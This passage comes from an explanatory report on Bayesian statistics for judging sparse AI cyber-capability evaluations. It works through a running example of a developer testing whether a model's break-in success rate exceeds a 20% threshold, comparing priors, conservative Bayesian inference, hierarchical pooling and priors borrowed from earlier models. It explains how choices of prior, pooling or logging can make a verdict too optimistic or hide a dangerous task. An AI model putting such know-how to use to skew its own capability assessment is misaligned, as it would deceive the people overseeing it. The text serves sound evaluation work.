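The developer mainly wants the probability that θ is above the threshold. For whole numbers a and b, the probability that θ exceeds t under Beta(a, b) equals the probability of at most a − 1 successes in a + b − 1 runs at a success rate of t. Under Beta(1, 19) this is the chance of no success in 19 runs at 20%, or 0.8^19, which is 1.4%. Under Beta(3, 11) it is the chance of at most two successes in 13 runs, or 0.055 + 0.179 + 0.268, which is about 50%. The same calculation gives the probability that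 θ exceeds 20% in the other cases:

| Prior | Before any runs | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 13% | 1.4% | 46% | under 0.00001% | 97.8% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 80% | 8.6% | 84% | under 0.00001% | 99.3% |
| Beta(3, 1) | 99% | 50% | 97% | under 0.00001% | 99.7% |

The three evaluators disagree widely after ten runs and agree for practical purposes after 100, but that agreement also depends on the result. If the model succeeds in 13 of 100 runs, their probabilities are 1.9%, 4.3% and 10.1%, so the highest is still about five times the lowest.

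The "before any runs" column shows that the uniform prior, which evaluators often treat as neutral, starts with an 80% probability that the model is dangerous, because 80% of the range from 0 to 100% lies above the 20% threshold. Bowyer and colleagues use this prior so that the benchmark results determine the error bars, rather than strong beliefs about the model, which is a fair reason when the aim is an interval. After ten failures, the probability that the model is dangerous is 8.6% under the uniform prior and 3.2% under the Jeffreys prior, which is also meant to be neutral.

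### From a probability to a verdict

Whether 8.6% is too high depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let M be the cost of clearing a model whose success rate is above the threshold, and D the cost of delaying one whose rate is below it. If p is the posterior probability that θ exceeds the threshold, clearing the model has an expected cost of p · M and delaying it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · D. Delay is the cheaper choice when

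p · M > (1 − p) · D, or equivalently p > D / (M + D)

If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as a needless delay, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%, and if the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%.

At 5%, the verdict on ten clean runs (runs without a success) flips with the prior:

| Method | Result after 0 of 10 | Verdict | Clean runs needed to clear the model |
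|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 1.4% above threshold | clear | 5 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 3.2% above threshold | clear | 9 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 8.6% above threshold | delay | 13 |
| One-sided 95% confidence bound | θ below 25.9% | delay | 14 |
| Beta(3, 1) | 50% above threshold | delay | 27 |

The first evaluator would change her decision only if a miss were more than about 68 times as bad as a delay. The second evaluator's decision changes at a ratio of about 11. After three successes in ten runs, the 5% rule requires delay under every prior in the table. If a miss and a delay were equally bad, however, the first evaluator would narrowly clear the model, since her posterior probability is 46%.

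The confidence bound doesn't rule out the threshold, since 25.9% is above 20%. It nearly matches the result from the uniform prior because the two calculations are almost the same. A model exactly at the threshold fails all ten runs with probability 0.8^10, or 10.7%. The uniform posterior puts a probability of 0.8^11, or 8.6%, above the threshold, as if the model had failed one more run. In the frequentist test, the 5% limits how often the developer would clear a model exactly at the threshold, whereas in the Bayesian rule it comes from the ratio of costs.

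The rule makes the crude assumption that missing a model with a 21% success rate is as bad as missing one with a 90% success rate. A developer who could estimate the harm at each value of θ would instead average that harm over the posterior, and the answer would then also depend on the shape of the prior far above the threshold.

Neither the 20% threshold nor the ratio of 19 comes from a real safety policy. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) tabulated the cyber thresholds that leading developers had published, and none of them is a success rate on a test. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, applies when a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The most numerical threshold, from the company Magic, is at least a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs. Jackson and her colleagues argue that thresholds should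 be quantitative, so that developers can tell when they are getting close. Until thresholds are quantitative, a developer who reports a posterior probability has to decide in some other way what it should trigger.

### Could the capability be absent?

All the Beta priors above assign zero probability to a success rate of exactly zero. An evaluator who thinks a model might be unable to do the task at all can instead put 50% probability on θ = 0 and spread the other 50% uniformly from 0 to 1. Statisticians call the probability at zero a point mass.

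If the capability is absent, ten failures are certain. Under the uniform half of the prior, the average probability of ten failures is 1/11. The posterior probability of absence is therefore

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/11) = 11/12, or 91.7%

The remaining 8.3% follows the uniform-prior posterior, which has 8.6% of its probability above the threshold. Multiplying the two gives a 0.7% probability of being above the threshold. Under this prior, the model is cleared after ten clean runs and would have been cleared after five.

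Placing the lump at exactly zero barely affects that result. If the evaluator instead spreads it evenly between 0% and 1%, she still gets 0.7%. The result for the 20% threshold depends on her having put half of her belief at or close to zero before the first run.

The point mass at zero has a large effect when someone uses the posterior to predict many future attempts. After ten failures, a model has about a 1% chance of failing all of the next thousand attempts under the uniform prior, and a 92% chance under the point-mass prior. Ten runs can hardly distinguish a success rate of zero from one in a thousand, so the confidence in the second forecast comes from the prior rather than the runs. A single success proves that the capability is present and removes the point mass, so after one success in ten runs the probability that the rate is above the threshold is 32%.

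Engineers sometimes have grounds for such an assumption. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) includes a probability that a program is free of faults, for cases where that is a real possibility. A simple shutdown routine might qualify if engineers have checked its logic line by line. Nobody can inspect a large language model that way and establish that it has no way to break into a network. A capable model can also fail every run because its token budget is small, as AISI's results on The Last Ones suggest.

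### Rates of one in a thousand

A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can retry easily. At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A developer might therefore reasonably want a threshold of 0.1% for some capabilities, but ten runs are close to useless for testing against it. A model with a success rate of 0.1% fails all ten runs 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% does so 99.9% of the time. These likelihoods are almost equal, so ten failures barely change the prior odds between the two rates.

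Suppose an evaluator uses a Beta(1, 999) prior, which has a mean of 0.1%. Her probability that the rate exceeds 0.1% is 36.8% before the runs and 36.4% after ten failures. With the uniform prior, that probability falls from 99.9% to 98.9%. With the point-mass prior, it falls from 50% to 8%, because ten failures are unlikely at the high rates included in the prior's uniform half. After the same ten failures, the probability ranges from 8% to 99% depending only on the prior.

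Safety engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. According to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), 4,602 representative demands without a failure support 99% confidence that a program fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per run on long terminal tasks, so 4,602 runs would cost about $1.8 million.

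Stricter targets are out of reach. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for civil aircraft. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine. They stress that better statistical models would not help, because the failure record contains too little information. Other evidence, such as the quality of the design process, raises the level of reliability that engineers can justify, but in their judgement not by enough. In Bayesian terms, that evidence goes into the prior, so a claim about a very rare event is only about as good as the argument for its prior.

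### Testing the verdict against several priors

Since the prior can decide the verdict, an evaluator should at least try more than one. In a prior sensitivity analysis, she fixes the threshold and the cut-off, chooses a set of priors that informed critics might defend, repeats the calculation under each and reports all the answers. As with the type of interval, it is best to choose the priors before the runs, because someone who has already seen ten failures can easily find a prior that clears the model. In the example, three successes in ten runs lead to delay under every prior in the table. With ten failures, the verdict depends on the prior, and the developer can respond with more runs. It would take three more failures in a row to clear the model under the uniform prior, or 17 under Beta(3, 1).

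An analyst can also start from the verdict and work out which priors support it. Among priors of the form Beta(1, b), the posterior probability that the success rate exceeds 20% after ten failures in ten runs is 0.8^(10 + b), which drops below 5% once b is larger than about 3.4. A developer can then report that ten failures clear the model for anyone who starts with one imagined success and at least three and a half imagined failures, which means a prior mean below about 23%. Readers can judge whether their own prior fits that description, so the developer doesn't have to persuade them that any one prior is correct.

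The Beta priors here are all smooth curves, and a differently shaped prior that expresses the same broad beliefs might lead to another verdict. An evaluator can address this by fixing only the beliefs they can defend and searching all the priors consistent with them. The search needs those constraints because a prior that puts all its probability on a rate of 25% will keep it there even after a million failures.

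### The worst prior that fits a stated belief

Researchers at City St George's, University of London, and their collaborators have developed this idea for safety-critical software under the name conservative Bayesian inference. Bishop and his co-authors introduced it after reflecting on the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in the reactor's main protection system was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, after a review of the whole plant found this sufficient.

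Bishop and colleagues wanted to know whether a common informal argument was sound. An expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, and concludes that it must be safe to treat one in 1,000 as certain. She has said nothing about her remaining 1% of doubt, however. In the worst case it all belongs to a system that fails every time, and then the probability of failure on the next demand is

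0.99 · 0.00001 + 0.01 · 1 ≈ 1%

which is ten times the figure she wanted to claim. Bishop and his co-authors accept that this is "very unforgiving" until extensive failure-free operation supplements the belief. A few clean runs already make a system that always fails impossible, so testing and the stated belief work together.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, solved a version for self-driving cars that fits the developer's question well. The assessor states only a confidence w that the rate of fatal accidents per mile is at most some engineering goal ε. She then wants to claim that the rate is at most p, a less demanding level, after n miles without a fatality. The worst prior consistent with her belief has just two points. It puts w at exactly ε, because among the good rates this one explains the clean record least well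 and so gains least from it. It puts the remaining 1 − w just above p, the rate that breaks the claim while explaining the clean record best. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence that any consistent prior allows:

w(1 − ε)^n / [ w(1 − ε)^n + (1 − w)(1 − p)^n ]

American drivers in 2013 had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Suppose a company is 90% confident, before road testing, that its cars are a hundred times safer. Under a conservative Bayesian analysis, it needs 69 million fatality-free miles to claim with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. With only 10% prior confidence, it needs 476 million. The classical calculation requires 275 million whatever the company believes, and a uniform prior requires one mile less. The conservative Bayesian analysis may therefore require less testing than the frequentist one, because the stated belief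 is used as given and the conservative assumptions cover only what the assessor left unspecified.

In the running example the harmful event is a success by the model. Let the developer have confidence w that θ is at most 5%, and no other view. After ten failures, the highest probability above 20% that her belief allows is

(1 − w) · 0.8^10 / [ w · 0.95^10 + (1 − w) · 0.8^10 ]

With w at 50% this is 15%, and with w at 90% it is 2.0%. It reaches the 5% cut-off when w is about 77%. Ten clean runs can therefore clear the model under every consistent prior if the developer can justify a prior probability of at least 77% that the success rate is no more than 5%. Results from earlier models might help justify this. Five clean runs would be enough with w at 90%, but 18 would be needed at 50% and 30 at 10%.

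The same formula shows how much of a reassuring answer comes from the shape of the prior. Beta(1, 9) puts a 37% probability on rates of 5% or less, and after ten failures its posterior probability above the threshold was 1.4%. Among all priors that share the 37%, the worst gives a posterior probability of 23%. For the point-mass prior, the posterior probability can rise from 0.7% to 9.7% if the developer keeps the 50% chance that the capability is absent but no longer assumes that the other half is uniform. The model was cleared under both original priors, but the verdicts depended on details that the evaluator probably never meant to assert.

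### Limits of the conservative approach

Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that is conservative for one quantity can be far too optimistic for another. Suppose the developer is 50% confident that θ is at most 5%, and wants the expected success rate after ten failures instead of the probability that θ exceeds 20%. The worst prior for the expected rate puts the other half of its probability at a θ of about 16%. If she reused that prior for the threshold question, she would get a zero probability that θ exceeds 20%, when the true worst case is 15%.

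The method can also require far more testing. Salako and Muhammad took a uniform prior on a program's failure rate and kept only the probabilities that it gives to three ranges of rates. With the full uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure were enough to support each of three claims about future operation, such as a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands. With the worst priors consistent with those probabilities, the number rose to between about 39,000 and 52,000, depending on the claim and the boundaries of the ranges. The increase shows how much the lower number depended on the smooth shape of the uniform prior, though it could equally be read as a sign that the method is too pessimistic.

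Some weak beliefs can never support a claim. If the developer says only that the capability has a 50% chance of being absent, one success rules out that possibility, and her stated belief allows all the remaining probability to lie just above the threshold. No number of later failures would then be enough to clear the model. Salako and Muhammad describe the same effect for programs that might be free of faults, and defend it as an honest report of how little the assessor has justified. Runs without a success also can never support a claim stricter than the stated goal. A developer whose only belief concerns rates of 5% or less could run the model ten thousand times without a success and still be unable to claim a rate below 1%, because all her confidence might lie at exactly 5%. Most people would call that perverse. She can fix it by stating a further belief about lower rates, but she then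 has to defend that belief too.

Salako and Muhammad also distinguish conservative analysis from robust analysis. A robust Bayesian analysis finds the lowest and highest answers that a class of priors allows, and the gap between them measures how much the prior matters. For a developer who is 50% confident that θ is at most 5%, the probability that θ is above the threshold after ten failures can be anywhere from 0% to 15%. In a conservative analysis, only the 15% has to be acceptable. That suits a safety case where a miss would be a disaster. If needless delay would also do real harm, decision-makers should see the lower figure too.

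### When the runs are not what they seem

Trying different priors doesn't test the likelihood, which treats the runs as independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) point out that failures can cluster. Their model adds one number, λ, which is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. For the developer, λ is the probability that a success is followed by another success. If θ is 20% and the runs are independent, λ is also 20% and the probability of ten failures in a row is 11%. If λ is 50%, that probability rises to 24%. If λ is 100%, every run has the same result as the first, and the probability is 80%.

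In that last case, ten runs provide only as much evidence as one. A uniform prior then leaves a 64% probability that θ exceeds the threshold, compared with 8.6% for independent runs, so the assumption about dependence can matter more than the choice between the priors in the table. Salako and Zhao consider independence reasonable when the software and its surroundings effectively reset between demands. Evaluators do something similar when they start each run in a fresh copy of the practice network. However, a fault shared by every copy, such as a broken tool, would still make all ten runs fail together. Salako and Zhao let the assessor state how much she doubts independence and include that doubt in their worst-case calculation.

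Incomplete records can also make a verdict too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that count a safety monitor's failures without recording whether each was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. Similarly, an evaluation log that records only "failed" doesn't distinguish a model that tried and could not get in from one that refused to try. If four of the ten failures were refusals, only six runs tested the skill, and under the uniform prior the probability that θ exceeds 20% is 21% instead of 8.6%.

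## What happens when the prior is built from other tasks and earlier models?

So far, the evaluators have stated the priors. But a developer with only ten runs usually also has results from the same model on other tasks and from earlier models on the same task. A hierarchical model, like the one Bowyer and colleagues used for grouped runs, can estimate the prior from these results. This can make an estimate from ten runs more precise. But it can also miss a dangerous capability on one task because the results on other tasks were harmless, or understate a new model's ability because its predecessor was weaker.

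### Five tasks with ten runs each

Suppose the developer runs a model ten times on each of five practice networks and counts 0, 0, 1, 1 and 6 successes. She could analyse each network separately (no pooling), which gives an estimate of 60% for the fifth. Or she could assume that all five have the same success rate (complete pooling), which gives 8/50, or 16%. The pooled estimate is below the 20% threshold, even though the model broke into the fifth network in six of ten runs.

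Partial pooling gives estimates between these extremes. A simple version has four steps:

1. Assume that the five rates come from a Beta distribution with mean μ and a weight of κ pseudo-runs, so that a = κμ and b = κ(1 − μ).
2. Estimate μ by the overall fraction, 16%.
3. Estimate κ from the spread. If every network had a rate of 16%, the observed fractions would have a variance of about 0.16 · 0.84 / 10 = 0.0134. Their actual variance is 0.063, or 4.7 times as much. The Beta assumption predicts a ratio of 1 + 9/(κ + 1), and setting this equal to 4.7 gives κ ≈ 1.4.
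4. Add the pseudo-runs to each network's real runs. The estimate for the fifth network is (0.23 + 6) / (1.44 + 10), or 54%.

The fifth estimate moves only from 60% to 54% because the five results differ so much that the shared distribution must be broad. Had the results been more alike, κ would have been larger and the pull stronger:

| Result | No pooling | κ = 1.4 | κ = 10 | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
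| 0 of 10 | 0% | 2% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 11% | 13% | 16% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 54% | 38% | 16% |

The pull also weakens as the number of runs grows. With κ at 1.4, a network with 3 successes in 5 runs gets an estimate of 50%, and one with 60 in 100 gets 59%. Run counts are often uneven when evaluators save money by ending tests early on tasks where the model behaves consistently. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends partial pooling for such data, because it gives more stable estimates of overall performance than either pooling all tasks together or estimating each one separately.

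Five tasks provide little information about κ, however. The 50 results are only about 1.6 times as probable with κ at 1.4 as with κ at 10, but the fifth estimate is 54% with κ at 1.4 and 38% with κ at 10. A fully Bayesian hierarchical model therefore puts priors on μ and κ and averages over their plausible values.

### How HiBayES models evaluation results

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software package from AISI for fitting such models. They work with log-odds, where a rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 5% becomes about −2.9. In slightly simplified notation, their model for one AI system on several domains is:

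- correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)
- logit(p_j) ~ Normal(μ, σ)
- μ = m + s · z, with m ~ Normal(0, 1), s ~ HalfNormal(0.5) and z ~ Normal(0, 1)
- σ ~ HalfNormal(0.1)

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution", logit means log-odds, and a half-normal distribution is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. Here μ is the system's overall level and σ is the spread between domains. The package draws thousands of random samples from the posterior.

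In the paper's first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The posterior means were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, but the hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains. According to the paper, averaging the two domain scores gives the same midpoint but an unreliable standard error.

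The prior on σ deserves more attention than the paper gives it. HalfNormal(0.1) puts 95% probability on a spread below 0.2, which would give the domains almost the same success rate. Coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8 on the log-odds scale, but thousands of answers are enough to outweigh the prior, while fifty runs are not. If the developer used this statistical model for her five networks, it would estimate a success rate of about 19% for the fifth, despite six successes in ten runs. That is below the threshold and only a little above the estimates for the networks where the AI model never succeeded.

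Luettgau and colleagues use a looser model for agents. They tested o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, with ten runs per task. Most tasks had success rates of either 0% or 100%, so they let each task have its own rate, drawn from a Beta distribution as in the five-network example. The mean of that distribution depends on the AI system, the difficulty of the task and the reasoning effort. The distribution's weight, measured in pseudo-runs, has a broad prior with a mean of 10. This model had better estimated predictive accuracy than one without the extra variation between tasks. Under it, more reasoning effort appeared to help o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

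The paper presents GAIA as a case with few data. Each task does have few runs, but the dataset has 11,650 in total, with at least 789 for each AI system. That is enough to learn how tasks vary, but a developer with only one or five tasks can't expect the same benefit.

### A prior that expects moderate success rates

In the simpler HiBayES model, the Normal(0, 1) prior on the log-odds of overall performance puts 95% of its probability on success rates between about 12% and 88%. The term s · z widens this range only to roughly 10% to 90%. Luettgau and colleagues call such priors mildly informative, which is fair for question-and-answer benchmarks. But the prior on overall performance is strong for a dangerous capability that may be nearly absent, because it assigns a probability of only about 1 in 600 to a success rate of 5% or less.

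Suppose an evaluator uses Normal(0, 1) as her prior for the single practice network in the running example. The effect on ten clean runs is large:

| Prior | Mean after 0 of 10 | 95% credible interval | Probability above 20% | Clean runs needed at the 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 4.5% | 0.005% to 21.7% | 3.2% | 9 |
| Uniform | 8.3% | 0.23% to 28.5% | 8.6% | 13 |
| Normal(0, 1) on log-odds | 17% | 4.4% to 38% | 32% | 23 |

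The model never succeeded, yet the interval in the last row excludes every rate below 4.4%. This error is on the cautious side when deciding whether to clear the model, but it would be misleading in a report on whether the model has the capability at all. The statistical model for GAIA is less restrictive because it adds several terms of this kind, and its prior for a task's average rate extends from under 2% to over 98%.

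Luettgau and colleagues respond to the complaint that priors are subjective by noting that they are stated openly, so other researchers can criticise them. They also argue that a uniform prior is often unreasonable, because evaluators know that hard tasks produce fewer successes and may have results from the same model family. That argument is sound, and it also counts against using Normal(0, 1) for a very hard task. They recommend a prior predictive check, in which the evaluator simulates results from the prior before seeing the data and asks whether they look plausible. Normal(0, 1) would fail this check for a very hard task, because almost none of the simulated success rates would be close to zero.

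### Close calls and equivalence

The same paper imagines a safety threshold of 25% correct answers and asks whether a score of 24.9% is harmless and one of 25.1% risky. Luettgau and colleagues reply that decisions should account for uncertainty, for instance by checking whether the credible interval contains the threshold. With either 249 or 251 correct answers out of 1,000, the posterior probability that the model's true accuracy is above 25% is close to one half, so the two scores look similar. A decision rule still needs a cut-off, and a model could fall just on either side of it. But if the cut-off is set by weighing the harms of the two possible mistakes, as in the 5% rule, both decisions have nearly the same expected harm at that point, so it matters little which one is made.

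The paper's rule for comparing two AI systems is harder to defend. It counts the systems as different if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. If the intervals overlap only partly, the result is inconclusive. The paper presents being able to conclude equivalence as an advantage over significance tests, which can't support a claim of no difference.

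One interval can contain another just because it comes from fewer runs. Suppose an older model succeeded in 150 of 1,000 runs, which under a uniform prior gives an interval from 13% to 17%, well below the threshold. A new model succeeds in three of ten runs, which gives an interval from 11% to 61%. The older model's interval lies inside the new one's, so the two models count as equivalent under the rule.

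The posterior for the difference instead gives a 93% probability that the new model's rate is higher, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +46 percentage points. To claim equivalence, the developer should first decide how large a difference would be negligible. If she chose 5 points, the probability that the two rates are that close would be only about 14%. The rule also makes equivalence easier to show with fewer runs, which is the wrong incentive for a safety test.

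Hariri and colleagues likewise advise declaring a difference only when intervals do not overlap. This rule is cautious but wastes information. For example, if one model succeeds in three of ten runs and another in none of ten, their intervals overlap, even though the posterior probability that the first model is better is 95.5%.

### Comparisons with other methods

Partial pooling can also be done with frequentist methods. Keller and colleagues used generalized linear mixed models, which also treat question difficulties as draws from a shared distribution but can produce ordinary confidence intervals. They evaluated 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). For generalized accuracy, the mixed models gave similar estimates to averaging the scores, but with narrower intervals.

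The extra precision comes from extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. NIST notes that the fitted difficulties also help find faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, they were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. These benchmarks contain many questions, so the results support modelling the structure of a large evaluation but are weaker evidence for narrow intervals from five tasks.

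*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared how four methods behave with less data: ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap over single items, a cluster bootstrap (which resamples whole groups of related results) and hierarchical Bayesian models. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The Bayesian estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to this.

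Stability is useful because a conclusion shouldn't depend on where the budget ran out, but stable estimates can still be inaccurate. A strong prior keeps estimates stable even when it is wrong. For example, a seventh success would hardly change the developer's 19% estimate for the fifth network. The study also found less bias in the Bayesian estimates on question-and-answer benchmarks, which is better evidence of accuracy, but its abstract reports only stability for the agentic benchmark.

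### Priors fitted to public results

Instead of stating a prior, an evaluator can fit one to published scores. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, did this for a competition in which programs predict how an AI system will do on a new benchmark. They reduced 17.7 million public responses to a prior mean m for each of 301 AI systems, plus a global mean of 50.7% for all others. The prior has the weight of two pseudo-runs, so after s successes in n observed outcomes the prediction is

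(2m + s) / (2 + n)

The organisers revealed at most 31 outcomes per system and benchmark. They scored predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25. In its single competition run, the method scored 0.188 averaged over sample sizes from 0 to 31, which is 24.6% lower.

The fitted prior contributed little to this result. On a public set of 79 combinations of system and benchmark, the method scored 0.2003, while the same formula with m fixed at 50% scored 0.1996. Two pseudo-runs with a mean of 50% are exactly the uniform prior, so the millions of responses behind the fitted prior did not improve the score on average. Increasing the prior's weight from two pseudo-runs to 32 worsened the score to 0.229. Before any outcomes were available, the fitted prior scored 0.253, slightly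 worse than always predicting 50%. Ergun and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted mean did not help on this set. They also note that 46 of the 79 combinations had to use the global mean, so the test provides less evidence about priors for well-documented systems.

Other fitted priors do help when many tasks come from the same benchmark. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Polo and Mesquita (2026) tried to predict the results of 60 attempts per task from only five runs, which matters when an attacker can retry. Using each task's observed success rate directly would give any task with no successes in five runs a zero chance of success in 60 attempts. They instead assumed that the task success rates follow a mixture of one to four Beta distributions, fitted that mixture to all the results, and calculated the long-run figures from it.

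The test covered 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded runs per task. It involved predicting two quantities: the chance that all 60 attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success averaged over 1 to 60 attempts. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, the average error fell from 13.7 to 1.4 percentage points. On one collection of mathematics benchmarks with 30 tasks each, it fell from 12.9 to 4.8 points. Standard direct estimators were more accurate when there were already as many runs as attempts being predicted.

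On a 30-task mathematics benchmark with five runs per task, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, and they contained the 80-run reference value for all 20 models tested. The mixture can't remove the uncertainty from having only 30 tasks. It also couldn't be fitted if there were only one practice network.

### When pooling hides the dangerous task

Evaluators are often right to shrink extreme results. If a model has a 10% success rate on each of 50 tasks, there is a 47% chance that at least one task will show four or more successes in ten runs. A developer who took the highest raw score at face value would raise many false alarms. Luck is a poor explanation for six successes in ten runs, though, because a 10% success rate would produce that result in only about one in 7,000 sets of ten runs.

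Moderate pooling would not hide the fifth network. With κ at 10, its estimate falls to 38%, but the probability that its rate exceeds 20% is still about 96%. A prior that rules out large differences between tasks, such as HalfNormal(0.1), could hide it, as could reporting only the overall average. A developer can guard against both by using a prior that allows a wide spread between tasks and publishing every task's raw count beside its pooled estimate. If her policy covers any successful break-in, she should also calculate the probability that at least one task is above the threshold, since the average can be below it even when one task is above.

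Pooling also assumes the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that before the runs she has no reason to expect a higher rate on one than on another. If she knows the fifth network has an old, unpatched server, the assumption is false. She can add that feature to the model, as Luettgau and colleagues did with task difficulty, or analyse the network separately.

### When the last model is a poor guide to the next

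Luettgau and colleagues suggest that evaluators could store the posterior from each evaluation and use it as the prior for the next. This would save runs if models changed slowly. Suppose the previous model failed all of 100 runs on the practice network. With a uniform prior, the stored posterior is Beta(1, 101). If the new model then succeeds in three of ten runs, the updated mean is 3.6%, and the probability of exceeding the threshold is less than one in ten million, because the calculation treats the old model's failures as if they were the new model's. Even ten successes in ten runs would raise that probability to only about 0.1%.

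Research on predicting scores gives some reason to expect this problem in practice. Zhang and co-authors, cited by Tironi and colleagues, found that methods that use past models' results to estimate a full benchmark score from a few items rarely beat the plain average of a random sample when the target was a stronger model. A later group reported that a Bayesian method for choosing the items can beat that average. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing scores from its results on other benchmarks, and its error varied about 40-fold among 84 models. A prior built from other evaluations can therefore be far less accurate for some models than for others.

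Medical statisticians have long faced the same difficulty when they add data from earlier trials to a new one. One of their remedies, the power prior, counts each old result as a fraction of a new one. At a weight of 10%, the 100 old failures count as ten, and the prior is Beta(1, 11).

A robust mixture prior instead lets the new results determine how much the old ones count. It combines a prior from the earlier data with a vague one:

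w · Beta(1, 1) + (1 − w) · Beta(1, 101)

In *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, the weight w on the vague part is the prior probability that the old and new data conflict. Bayes' rule updates this weight too. Three successes in ten runs are about 180 times as probable under Beta(1, 1) as under Beta(1, 101), so w rises from 10% to 95%, and the old model's failures lose nearly all their influence. If all ten runs fail instead, w falls to about 1%, and the analysis uses the old results almost in full.

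| Prior based on 100 earlier failures | Above 20% after 0 of 10 | Above 20% after 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | under 0.00001% | under 0.00001% |
| Power prior, 10% weight | 0.9% | 37% |
| Mixture, w = 10% | 0.1% | 80% |
| Mixture, w = 50% | 0.8% | 83% |
| Uniform, earlier runs ignored | 8.6% | 84% |

At the 5% cut-off, both mixtures lead to clearing the model after ten failures and delaying it after three successes. After one success in ten runs, the decision depends on w. The probability of exceeding the threshold is 3.5% with w at 10%, so the model is cleared, and 17% with w at 50%, so it is delayed.

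There is no agreed way to choose w. In principle it expresses a belief about whether the old data apply, according to *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data*, but statisticians often choose it to give the whole procedure an acceptable false positive rate. *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* describes a trial design that puts 50% on the vague part because the earlier patients may differ considerably from the new ones. For a model trained with much more computing power than its predecessor, putting 50% on the vague part seems a more sensible starting point than 10%.

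Evaluators can also check whether the prior conflicts with the new results by calculating how probable those results would be if the prior were right. Under Beta(1, 101), the probability of three or more successes in ten runs is about 1 in 1,800, so a developer who sees that many should stop relying on the old results. The probability of at least one success is 9%, which few people would find alarming. A model at the 20% threshold produces at most one success in ten runs 38% of the time, so the check would often miss a real jump in capability. It also can't detect weak elicitation, because the results of a new model that fails for lack of tokens look just like its predecessor's.

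To deal with these problems, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks drug companies to justify and fix their priors before a trial starts, according to a summary by Becaris Publishing of the agency's draft guidance of January 2026. Companies should also check whether the prior conflicts with the data, and repeat the analysis with other plausible priors and other amounts of borrowing. AI developers could adopt the same steps, but they should also adjust for progress between models. Patients in a new trial may do better or worse than those in an old one, and the vague part of a mixture prior allows for either. New AI models are usually more capable than the ones they replace, so a developer who builds a prior from the last model should raise the prior's mean as well as reduce its weight.

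## How have developers and government institutes reported sparse results?

In the running example, the developer could publish a posterior, an interval or just the count. OpenAI mostly published counts and percentages for GPT-6 Astra, its strongest released model. A system card is the safety report that a developer issues with a new model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers dozens of evaluations, but its text gives no interval for those with the least data and no prior for any result in the assessment of Astra.

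### A "Critical" verdict from a few dozen targets

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls a model's cyber capability Critical if the model can, without human help, either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By the time the system card appeared on September 3, OpenAI had concluded that Astra meets the Critical level.

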